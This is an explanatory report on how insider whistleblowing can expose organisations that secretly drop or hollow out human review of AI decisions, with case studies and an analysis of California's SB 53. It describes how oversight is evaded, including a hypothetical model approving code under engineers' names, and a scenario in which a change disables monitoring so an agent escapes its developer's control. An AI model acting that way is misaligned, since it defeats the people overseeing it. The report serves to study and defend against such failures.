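# Insider whistleblowing as a way to detect the secret removal of human oversight

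## What is secret removal of human oversight, and who inside would notice it?

Companies and governments that hand work to AI systems often promise that people will review what those systems do. Secret removal of human oversight occurs when an organisation ends that review, or reduces it to a formality, and lets outsiders believe that it continues. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because a decision that someone examined looks the same to them as one that someone merely signed. Insiders, meaning employees, contractors or former workers who know from their work how the organisation makes decisions, may be able to tell the difference. Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

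Human oversight requires someone with the time, information and authority to check an AI system's decision and to stop or change it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign people to, train them for and give them the means to carry out, by monitoring the system and intervening. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so creates an illusion of human control. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets a similar standard for high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.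 For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits), two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

An oversight commitment can be a legal duty of this kind or a stated promise that people will review certain decisions. The difference matters to anyone thinking of reporting a breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may violate no existing law. Legal duties also take time to come into force. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists December 2027 as the start date for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for another.

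Partial removal is secret removal that affects only some decisions, teams or periods, so much of the promised review still takes place. It is much harder to detect than complete removal, which every reviewer would soon notice. When a company drops review for only some of the work, reviewers are still busy, approvals still accumulate in the records, and anyone who asks for proof can watch a real review.

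A developer would secretly remove human oversight mostly to save time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), and people read code much more slowly than models write it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if reviewers cannot keep pace with the company's model, Claude. A developer that skips human review saves money and gains on every rival that still keeps its promise to review. Announcing the change would reduce that gain, since customers and regulators could object and rivals could drop their own reviews too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the same temptation among countries that have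 agreed to restrain AI development, where a country that secretly breaks the agreement benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

### Four forms of removal

The crudest method is to drop the approval step for some cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues mention no promise to outsiders, so the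 case shows how human review can be removed, but not the deceit. Management judged success by the number of accepted changes, which did not reveal the decline in human review. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise either, so an outsider watching for faulty software would have had little evidence of the decline.

In nominal approval, the record shows a human sign-off, but the person did not, or could not, examine the decision. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites military officers who approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. A quota is enough to cause nominal approval. If a manager assigns one reviewer 400 changes in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each, whatever the policy requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the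 slide into rubber-stamping as the standard weakness of case-by-case approval at high volume, and developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that volume and productivity pressure lead to shallow or skipped review.

He and colleagues found traces of the same thing. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment isn't necessarily nominal, because a careful reviewer may read a change and find nothing to add. But approval can become nominal without anyone deciding that it should. It becomes secret removal once the people responsible for the promise learn that reviewers cannot keep up and still don't withdraw it.

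In the third form, an AI system approves under a person's name. This puts a false entry in the records, where dropping the approval step would leave a gap. It is technically easy because software generally records which account acted but cannot detect who or what was operating it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found something similar when they studied code review on GitHub, a platform where developers share and review software. Some automated reviewers used ordinary user accounts, so the researchers had to inspect suspicious accounts by hand. They removed 588 comments on AI-written changes because the data had wrongly credited those comments to people. That is a small number compared with the roughly 11,000 human comments in the same set, but nobody there was trying to hide anything.

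A company can also keep the review but narrow what it covers. If the company promised to review "significant" changes, a new internal guideline could say that changes to settings are not significant. If it promised to keep a human "in the loop", it could rely on the looser everyday meaning of that phrase. Researchers usually reserve the phrase for a person whose contribution the process cannot do without. A person *on* the loop, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains, stands outside the process and can step in to correct it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team on which AI agents do almost all the reviewing, and people may review proposed changes but do not have to. Lopopolo still writes that humans "always remain in the loop", only at a different layer of abstraction. OpenAI published this openly, about a test product, but a company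 that wanted to hide a loss of oversight could use the same wording.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) holds that genuine monitoring from outside the process may give better oversight than perfunctory approval within it. That may well be right, and it would be a reason to move people out of the approval step. But a company that promised human approval of every change breaks that promise if it switches to monitoring without telling people.

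Each form leaves different signs in front of different staff:

| | Step dropped | Nominal approval | AI signs under a name | Decisions reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Changes go live that never reached them | Their own seconds per case | Approvals in their history that they never gave | Some kinds of change stop arriving |
| Engineers who maintain the approval software | The rule that skips the step | Approvals seconds apart, hour after hour | The model's access to people's accounts | A new filter or label |
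| Managers who set quotas | Output outgrowing the review team | The arithmetic of cases per hour | More approvals than the team could give | Fewer cases in the review count |
| Compliance staff | Fewer approvals than changes | Full records, almost no rejections | Full records, often nothing odd | The new definition |
| Executives | A proposal to save time | Complaints about workload, if these travel upward | The decision, if they took it | The decision and the legal advice on wording |

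Nominal approval has the most witnesses because every hurried reviewer is one, though many will blame their own bad habits and feel complicit. False signatures and reclassification have far fewer witnesses, and each knows only part of what happened. For example, the engineer who adds a filter may never have read the public promise, while the compliance officer who knows the promise well may never see the filter.

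### From knowledge to action

For an insider to bring a removal to light, five things have to go right. Failure at any one of them keeps the secret.

1. An insider knows. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list who would have information if a state or company made false declarations about its AI work: the researchers and engineers who do the work, the officials who order or coordinate the violation, and the specialists who defeat the technical checks. They call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

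2. The insider recognises a breach. Watching a model approve code is not the same as watching a company break its word. Unreviewed code is ordinary in much of the software world; Duma and colleagues found that 61% of the AI-written changes in their main sample got no review at all. An engineer used to that may see nothing amiss. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read what their employer has declared, so that they can compare it with what they know.

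3. The insider reports it. The result is a tip, a single report from a whistleblower or another informant. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found that fear of retaliation (dismissal, harassment, legal threats or other harm for reporting), social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of cases. And these were the people who spoke up. Colleagues who stayed silent presumably felt at least as much.

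4. Someone believes the report. Partial removal makes this step harder, since the company can answer with thousands of genuine reviews. One attempt is often not enough: in Beri and Baker's sample half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, against more than 80% of the last ones.

5. Someone with power acts. That means demanding records, questioning staff and getting the review restored. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues propose escalating by degrees, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to, in extreme cases, a pause in computing while the inquiry runs. Speed matters here. Among the 19 cases in Beri and Baker's sample with ongoing wrongdoing and a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, which is a very long time in AI development.

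Logs and audits can also provide evidence. A log is a record, usually automatic, of which decisions an organisation took, when, and by whom or what. An audit is a planned examination of records, systems and staff by people charged with checking compliance. For example, He and colleagues worked out the decline in human review from the company's own history of 196,212 proposed changes. But a log may record a person's approval of work that the person never reviewed. An audit can check for this by testing the person who signed. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the responsible people to explain it without AI help. An engineer who never opened a change would struggle to explain it, but the test as designed requires only that the team as a whole understands the work, not that each named approver read each change.

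### An AI developer with a secret

Suppose an AI developer has publicly promised that a named engineer reviews every change its AI agents make to training code, which produces its next models, and to monitoring code, which watches the agents for misbehaviour. Mistakes in this code are unusually serious. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw that spreads from research code into a trained model is expensive to fix and may go undetected. The developer then lets another model approve 70% of the changes under engineers' names, and twelve people know about it.

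Suppose the agents propose 1,000 changes a week and the developer has twenty reviewing engineers. The approval software sends 300 changes to the engineers, who read them properly. The reviewing model handles the other 700, and the software enters an engineer's name on each. An engineer who checked the week's records would find about fifty approvals under her name and remember about fifteen, but she has no particular reason to check, because her queue is full and the reviews she does are real.

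The twelve are four engineers who maintain the approval software, three researchers who tuned the reviewing model, two managers, one member of the compliance staff and two executives. They have a decent excuse, because the reviewing model may be good at the job. Anthropic openly has Claude review proposed changes before they enter its codebase, and it found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The twelve could sincerely believe that the code is safer than before, but the promise was for review by a named engineer. If a regulator asks to see a review, the developer can show any of that week's 300.

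## Have insiders exposed hidden automation before?

Employees and internal documents have revealed missing or nominal human review at two American health insurers, in the Israeli army, at Meta and in Australia's welfare system. These cases prove that insiders can expose hidden automation, but not how often they do, because nobody can count the cases that stayed secret. Some of the software was much simpler than today's AI. Cigna used little more than a list of the tests it would pay for with each illness. But insiders faced the same question as they would at an AI developer, namely whether a person had really checked the machine's output.

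### Approval without examination

Many American states require one of a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical judgment. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, did neither for claims that went through a system called PxDx. Software flagged any test or treatment that did not match Cigna's list for the patient's illness, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening a file. According to internal records that ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reviewed in 2023, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

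A former Cigna doctor recalled handling fifty claims in ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. That is six times the speed in the records, but neither pace leaves time to open a file. Some of the best evidence came from Cigna itself, which sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If those figures cover the same two months as the total, three people signed most of the denials. A company that spends only a second on each case needs few reviewers, so fewer people witness the nominal approval than when a company rushes a large team.

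Other people at Cigna knew too. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, described it on the record. A former executive said that colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone" until Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. Two former Cigna doctors would not give their names for fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. By then, the system had been running for more than a decade. Patients had little chance of noticing because a denial could carry a medical director's signature, as it did when Cigna refused to cover one man's $350 blood test.

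Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A US House committee then asked for documents, joining several state and federal regulators already looking into the practice, as ProPublica later reported. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which Cigna members argue that the company broke California's rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

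At NaviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, reviewers had more time but little freedom to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in the private version of Medicare (US public insurance for older people), bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million others. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. Yet when the algorithm predicted that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A NaviHealth medical director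 had cited the prediction two days before the denial.

A single denial could have been a mistake, so it took staff and internal documents to show that NaviHealth was pushing its employees to follow an algorithm's predictions of how long patients would stay. The company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days and later tightened this to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a 16.6-day stay, 1% is about four hours. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who departed from it risked losing their jobs, according to STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*.

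*Denied by AI*, on the Goldsmith Awards site, credits the first tip to someone outside NaviHealth, an employee at a small nursing home who would have seen the effects of the denials but not the targets behind them. NaviHealth staff had raised alarms internally in 2021, and STAT (2023) obtained messages in which they complained that people higher up in the organisation were still overruling them. The public learned of those warnings in July 2023, one and a half to two and a half years later.

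UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage and told Healthcare Dive that a lawsuit filed in November 2023 had no merit. Potter, a writer on health insurance, reports that the suit has since survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, according to an article filed as testimony with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict, which suggests but does not establish that the tool caused it. According to the Goldsmith Awards page, the series prompted new federal rules, but at least some were already on the way, since Ross and Herman's first article mentions a proposal that Medicare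 officials had published the previous December.

In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call (Abraham, 2024), six intelligence officers described an Israeli system of the same name that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. At its peak, the system marked some 37,000 people as suspects. The army's stated rule is that an analyst must independently examine each target. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without that examination, after a check of several hundred names found the system right about 90% of the time. For alleged junior militants, an officer then checked only that the target was a man. Officers using the system approved military targets in as little as twenty seconds, and one said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

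The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that no AI system identifies militants. +972 had shared its material with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The officers' accounts support one another, but the twenty-second figure is one man's estimate of his own work, and outsiders cannot check it against the army's targeting records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets likely explain such hurried checks. The United States said it was looking at the report, according to Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*, and UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of AI in the attacks, according to the OECD's *UN Experts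 Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024).

### Review that disappeared

Australia's Robodebt scheme cut out most of the human work. Welfare officers had previously examined about 20,000 files a year in which tax records suggested that someone had understated their income. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details. In 2015 the government began replacing these checks with averaging, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even while they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. The department demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

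A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that Robodebt's designers wanted to reduce human involvement and preferably eliminate it. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, as many as officers had once reviewed in a year. By January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

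Frontline staff objected to robodebt early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, alleges that when she raised concerns that year, her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*). Staff who later wrote anonymously to the royal commission said that frontline workers and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). But the public learned of the errors mainly from people who received false debts, whose stories appeared widely in the press around the end of 2016.

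The government then deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In 2014 departmental lawyers had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman looked into the scheme in 2017, senior officials handed over that advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme followed the law. Ministers, who had insisted that the system had not changed, cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that it was legal, and averaging continued until November 2019. An insider willing to contradict the officials could have kept the Ombudsman from being misled.

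Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the social services department and one of the officials responsible, emailed her concerns about averaging while colleagues were still developing the scheme, according to The Mandarin. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that she later intentionally misled the Ombudsman. People who object to a practice at first may end up defending it, particularly once they share responsibility for it.

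The consequences were large but came slowly. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and an inquiry found that twelve officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, according to SBS. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two people, including Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred neither for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, a body to audit automated decisions and a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman. Blake is now suing the government over mistreatment that she says followed her complaints and worsened after she gave evidence to the Royal Commission. The government denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness.

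Reporters learned of Meta's plan much sooner. Teams of people had long assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might harm privacy, endanger children or spread falsehoods. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, revealed that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. It drew on internal documents and on current and former employees, some of whom feared retaliation. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

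Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. According to the documents, however, it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, so its assurance depends on what it counted as "low-risk". Employees told NPR that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had made privacy reviews compulsory, but that does not establish that people had to carry them out. Meta did not hide the change from its staff, since an executive described it on an internal message board in March 2025. NPR published the story at the end of May.

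### What the cases have in common

| Case | Review expected | What happened instead | Form of removal | Who told outsiders | Time before exposure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | A doctor's review before a medical denial | Batch signing, 1.2 seconds per claim | Nominal approval | Former doctors and executives, to the press | More than ten years | Scorecards and other company records |
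| nH Predict | Decisions by Medicare's criteria | Pressure to stay within 1% of the prediction | Nominal approval | A nursing-home employee, then NaviHealth staff, to the press | One and a half to two and a half years after staff objected | Targets and internal messages |
| Lavender | An analyst's independent examination | About 20 seconds to confirm the target was male | Nominal approval | Six officers, to the press | Under six months | Officers' testimony |
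| Robodebt | An officer's checks with recipients and employers | Debts from averaged income | Step dropped | Recipients, to the press; staff, later, to the royal commission | Over a year from the first pilots | Legal advice, emails and department figures |
| Meta's risk reviews | Human assessment, by custom | AI decisions in up to 90% of cases | Step dropped; cases classed as "low-risk" | Current and former staff, to the press | About two months | Internal slides and posts |

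None of the published accounts describes an insider who went to a regulator before the press had the story. Care providers, who were outsiders, had described NaviHealth's rigid criteria in comments to federal regulators before Ross and Herman published their first article. The known cases may exaggerate how much insiders prefer reporters, because a complaint to a regulator often stays confidential, while a conversation with a reporter becomes public if it leads to a story. The published accounts do suggest that staff often raise concerns within their own organisation first. Employees at NaviHealth and in the Australian welfare department both did, and neither organisation stopped the practice.

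Records of how long each review took are especially persuasive evidence that approval was nominal, and Cigna's were the strongest in any of these cases. Whether a reviewer was careful is always open to argument, but a company can't easily claim that a doctor studied a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Managers often keep such records to measure output. An insider at an AI developer might likewise find more evidence in a productivity dashboard than in the approval records, which would probably look complete.

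Insiders can also expose the partial removal of human review. Cigna used PxDx for only some claims, the officers described the twenty-second check for alleged junior militants, and Meta kept human review for some projects. But in each case the people involved could easily recognise the change, because the affected decisions got almost no human attention or management had announced the new process to staff. Employees would have much less to notice if a developer skipped review for one change in ten, with no obvious pattern.

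None of the five organisations had a machine sign in people's names without their knowledge. Cigna came closest, but its doctors pressed the button themselves. It is unclear from the known cases whether such false signatures are rare or are just the hardest form of hidden automation to discover.

The organisations also differed in how much they hid. Meta did not publicise its change, and it is unclear whether the change broke any promise to outsiders. The Australian government announced its automated system openly but concealed the legal problem with it. Cigna kept quiet about a practice its lawyers had approved, while a doctor's signature on a denial gave patients reason to think a doctor had judged their case. That comes close to secret removal, even if Cigna's executives believed it was legal. NaviHealth and the Israeli army publicly described a human role, but their own staff contradicted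 those descriptions. If the staff are right, these are the clearest examples of secret removal here.

Nobody has counted how many people knew in each case, but the number was almost certainly well above the twelve at the imagined AI developer. Many people at Cigna understood PxDx, yet it stayed out of the news for a decade, while Meta's plan leaked within about two months. One plausible reason is that Meta suddenly took away work that its reviewers thought protected the public, whereas PxDx had been routine for years and lawyers had approved it. Muney also told ProPublica that his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna, and insurance executives said that versions of it had existed throughout the industry. Staff at those companies must have known about them too.

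## What does American law protect, and does it cover broken oversight promises?

American law protects an employee who reports a secret removal of oversight mainly when the removal is illegal. In California, a large AI developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so if it breaks an oversight promise in that framework, any employee may report the breach to the state and sue if the company retaliates. If the promise exists only in an internal policy, breaking it may violate no law, and the employee may have no protection.

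According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), federal whistleblower protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside them.

### Which companies California's law covers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had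 more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies California's SB 53 covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But a month earlier, Winshell's (2025) investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, had described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

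One model above SB 53's computing-power threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. If a company's coding agents and the models they help to build all fall below the threshold, the company could drop human review of the agents' work without breaching SB 53, however capable the models are. Better algorithms make this more likely because they let developers build stronger models with the same computing power.

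An engineer who maintains approval software may not know how much computing power went into a model either. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them.

### Reporting a danger

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

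A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
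- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The last item covers only attacks and serious crimes that a model commits without supervision. It does not ban removing oversight itself, so it does not cover a missing code review.

Suppose the AI developer with the secret is a large frontier developer in California whose published framework promises that a named engineer will review every change its agents make to training and monitoring code. One of the four engineers who maintain the approval software wants to report that a model approves 700 changes a week under engineers' names. To report this as a danger, she has to connect those approvals to a catastrophe. For example, a bad change might stop the monitoring code from detecting misbehaviour, and an agent might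 then escape the developer's control and cause more than 50 deaths.

If she has found an approved change that disabled an alarm, she may well have reasonable cause to fear this. Her case is much weaker if she knows only that the model does most of the reviewing, particularly if the model catches more bugs than hurried engineers do.

An engineer who helps keep bad changes out of the monitoring code may not be a covered employee. She could argue that she is covered because she manages the risk of critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but warns that a narrow reading could cover only part of a company's safety team. Courts may have to settle the question.

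### Reporting a broken promise

The engineer's better option is to report that the developer broke the law by breaking its promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So a developer may lawfully replace its reviewing engineers with a model if it changes the framework and tells the public, but not while the framework still commits it to review by engineers.

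SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption could protect a spokesperson who repeated the promise without knowing about the reviewing model, but it is unlikely to protect the two executives who knew.

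Covered employees can report these violations under SB 53. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees in other roles. LawAI points out that employees now have legal protection when they contradict what their company publishes about its safety framework, provided they do so to the authorities.

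The engineer no longer has to predict a disaster or prove that her job concerns safety. She can report that the framework promised a named engineer would approve every change, and that a model approved 700 last week. A reviewing engineer who found approvals under her name that she never gave could make the same report, even if she didn't know who set up the scheme.

Partial removal of oversight gives the company more room to argue. Skipping a single review breaks a promise to review "every change", but if the company promised to review only "significant changes", it can dispute which changes were significant. A developer that skipped one change in ten might also argue that its claim of full review was not *materially* false. The duty to comply with the framework has no materiality requirement, so it is the safer basis for a report. However, SB 53 doesn't require a framework to promise human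 review of code, so a cautious company could leave that promise out.

### How small changes in the facts affect protection

Now suppose the engineer works for an outside contractor. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect only employees, so the developer could end her contract after she reports. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would be risking her contract on a future ruling. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

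Suppose instead that she is an employee but the developer had revenue of only $400 million last year. It is still a frontier developer, but SB 53 does not require it to follow a framework. She can report a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, because the ban on such statements applies to frontier developers of any size. But the state could not fine the company for it under SB 53, because the law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. If the company had never started training a model above the computing threshold, SB 53 would not apply at all, and she would need evidence that it had broken some other law, such as one against deceiving customers or investors.

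In the third variation, the large developer never published its promise. A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring its own internal policy, so the engineer would have to report a catastrophic danger or find a false statement somewhere else. The ban on false statements also covers unpublished ones, so it could apply if the developer falsely assured a customer or regulator that engineers reviewed all changes to the monitoring code, since that assurance concerns how it manages catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A summary could be misleading enough to report if it relied on human review that no longer took place.

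### After the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists as recipients of reports, though insiders at Cigna, NaviHealth and Meta took their evidence to journalists.

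Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This exception matters to the engineer because two executives are among the twelve people who know about the reviewing model. If her report describes the approvals without naming those executives, it may reach them, and they might guess who wrote it because so few people know about the model.

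Another problem with the internal channel, identified by LawAI, is that an employee needs only good faith to use it but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a hunch could therefore lose her anonymity and still not have SB 53's protection. Before using the channel, the engineer would be wise to make sure she can point to specific approvals.

If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case continues and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. These rules are generous to whistleblowers, but Luskin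 notes that SB 53 allows companies to require private arbitration and doesn't spell out back pay or other damages, so employees may have to litigate over what they can recover.

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to LawAI. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the whistleblower is probably a stronger deterrent.

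A large developer that breaks its framework or lies about it faces a bigger penalty, up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for it. The statute has no rule for counting violations when a company breaks the same promise repeatedly. A court could treat the use of the reviewing model as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or count each of the week's 700 approvals separately, with a maximum of $700 million. Under the first reading, the penalty for secretly removing oversight would be small for a company that saves millions on reviewers.

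No penalty or court ruling under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to be public yet. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports, which may show whether anyone has used the new protections.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

An earlier draft of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors, according to a California Legislature committee analysis, as the state's expert panel on frontier AI had recommended. Amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors and limited the new protections to covered employees. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

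Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the newspaper that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the protections unfairly, and that AI companies feared losing trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also treats trade secrets as a legitimate interest but concludes that SB 53 protects too few people. LawAI says one advantage of the restriction is that people who manage safety risks are well placed to judge them.

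That argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which take expertise to assess, but much weaker for broken promises, because people don't need safety expertise to notice that a model is signing in an engineer's name. Trade secrets are also a poor reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the Attorney General. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and lawmakers could have extended that exemption to contractors' reports.

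Compromise may have helped SB 53 pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader AI safety bill in 2024 after strong opposition from industry. By the time a California Assembly committee analyzed SB 53, Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. A broader law would have been better for insiders, but it might also have been vetoed.

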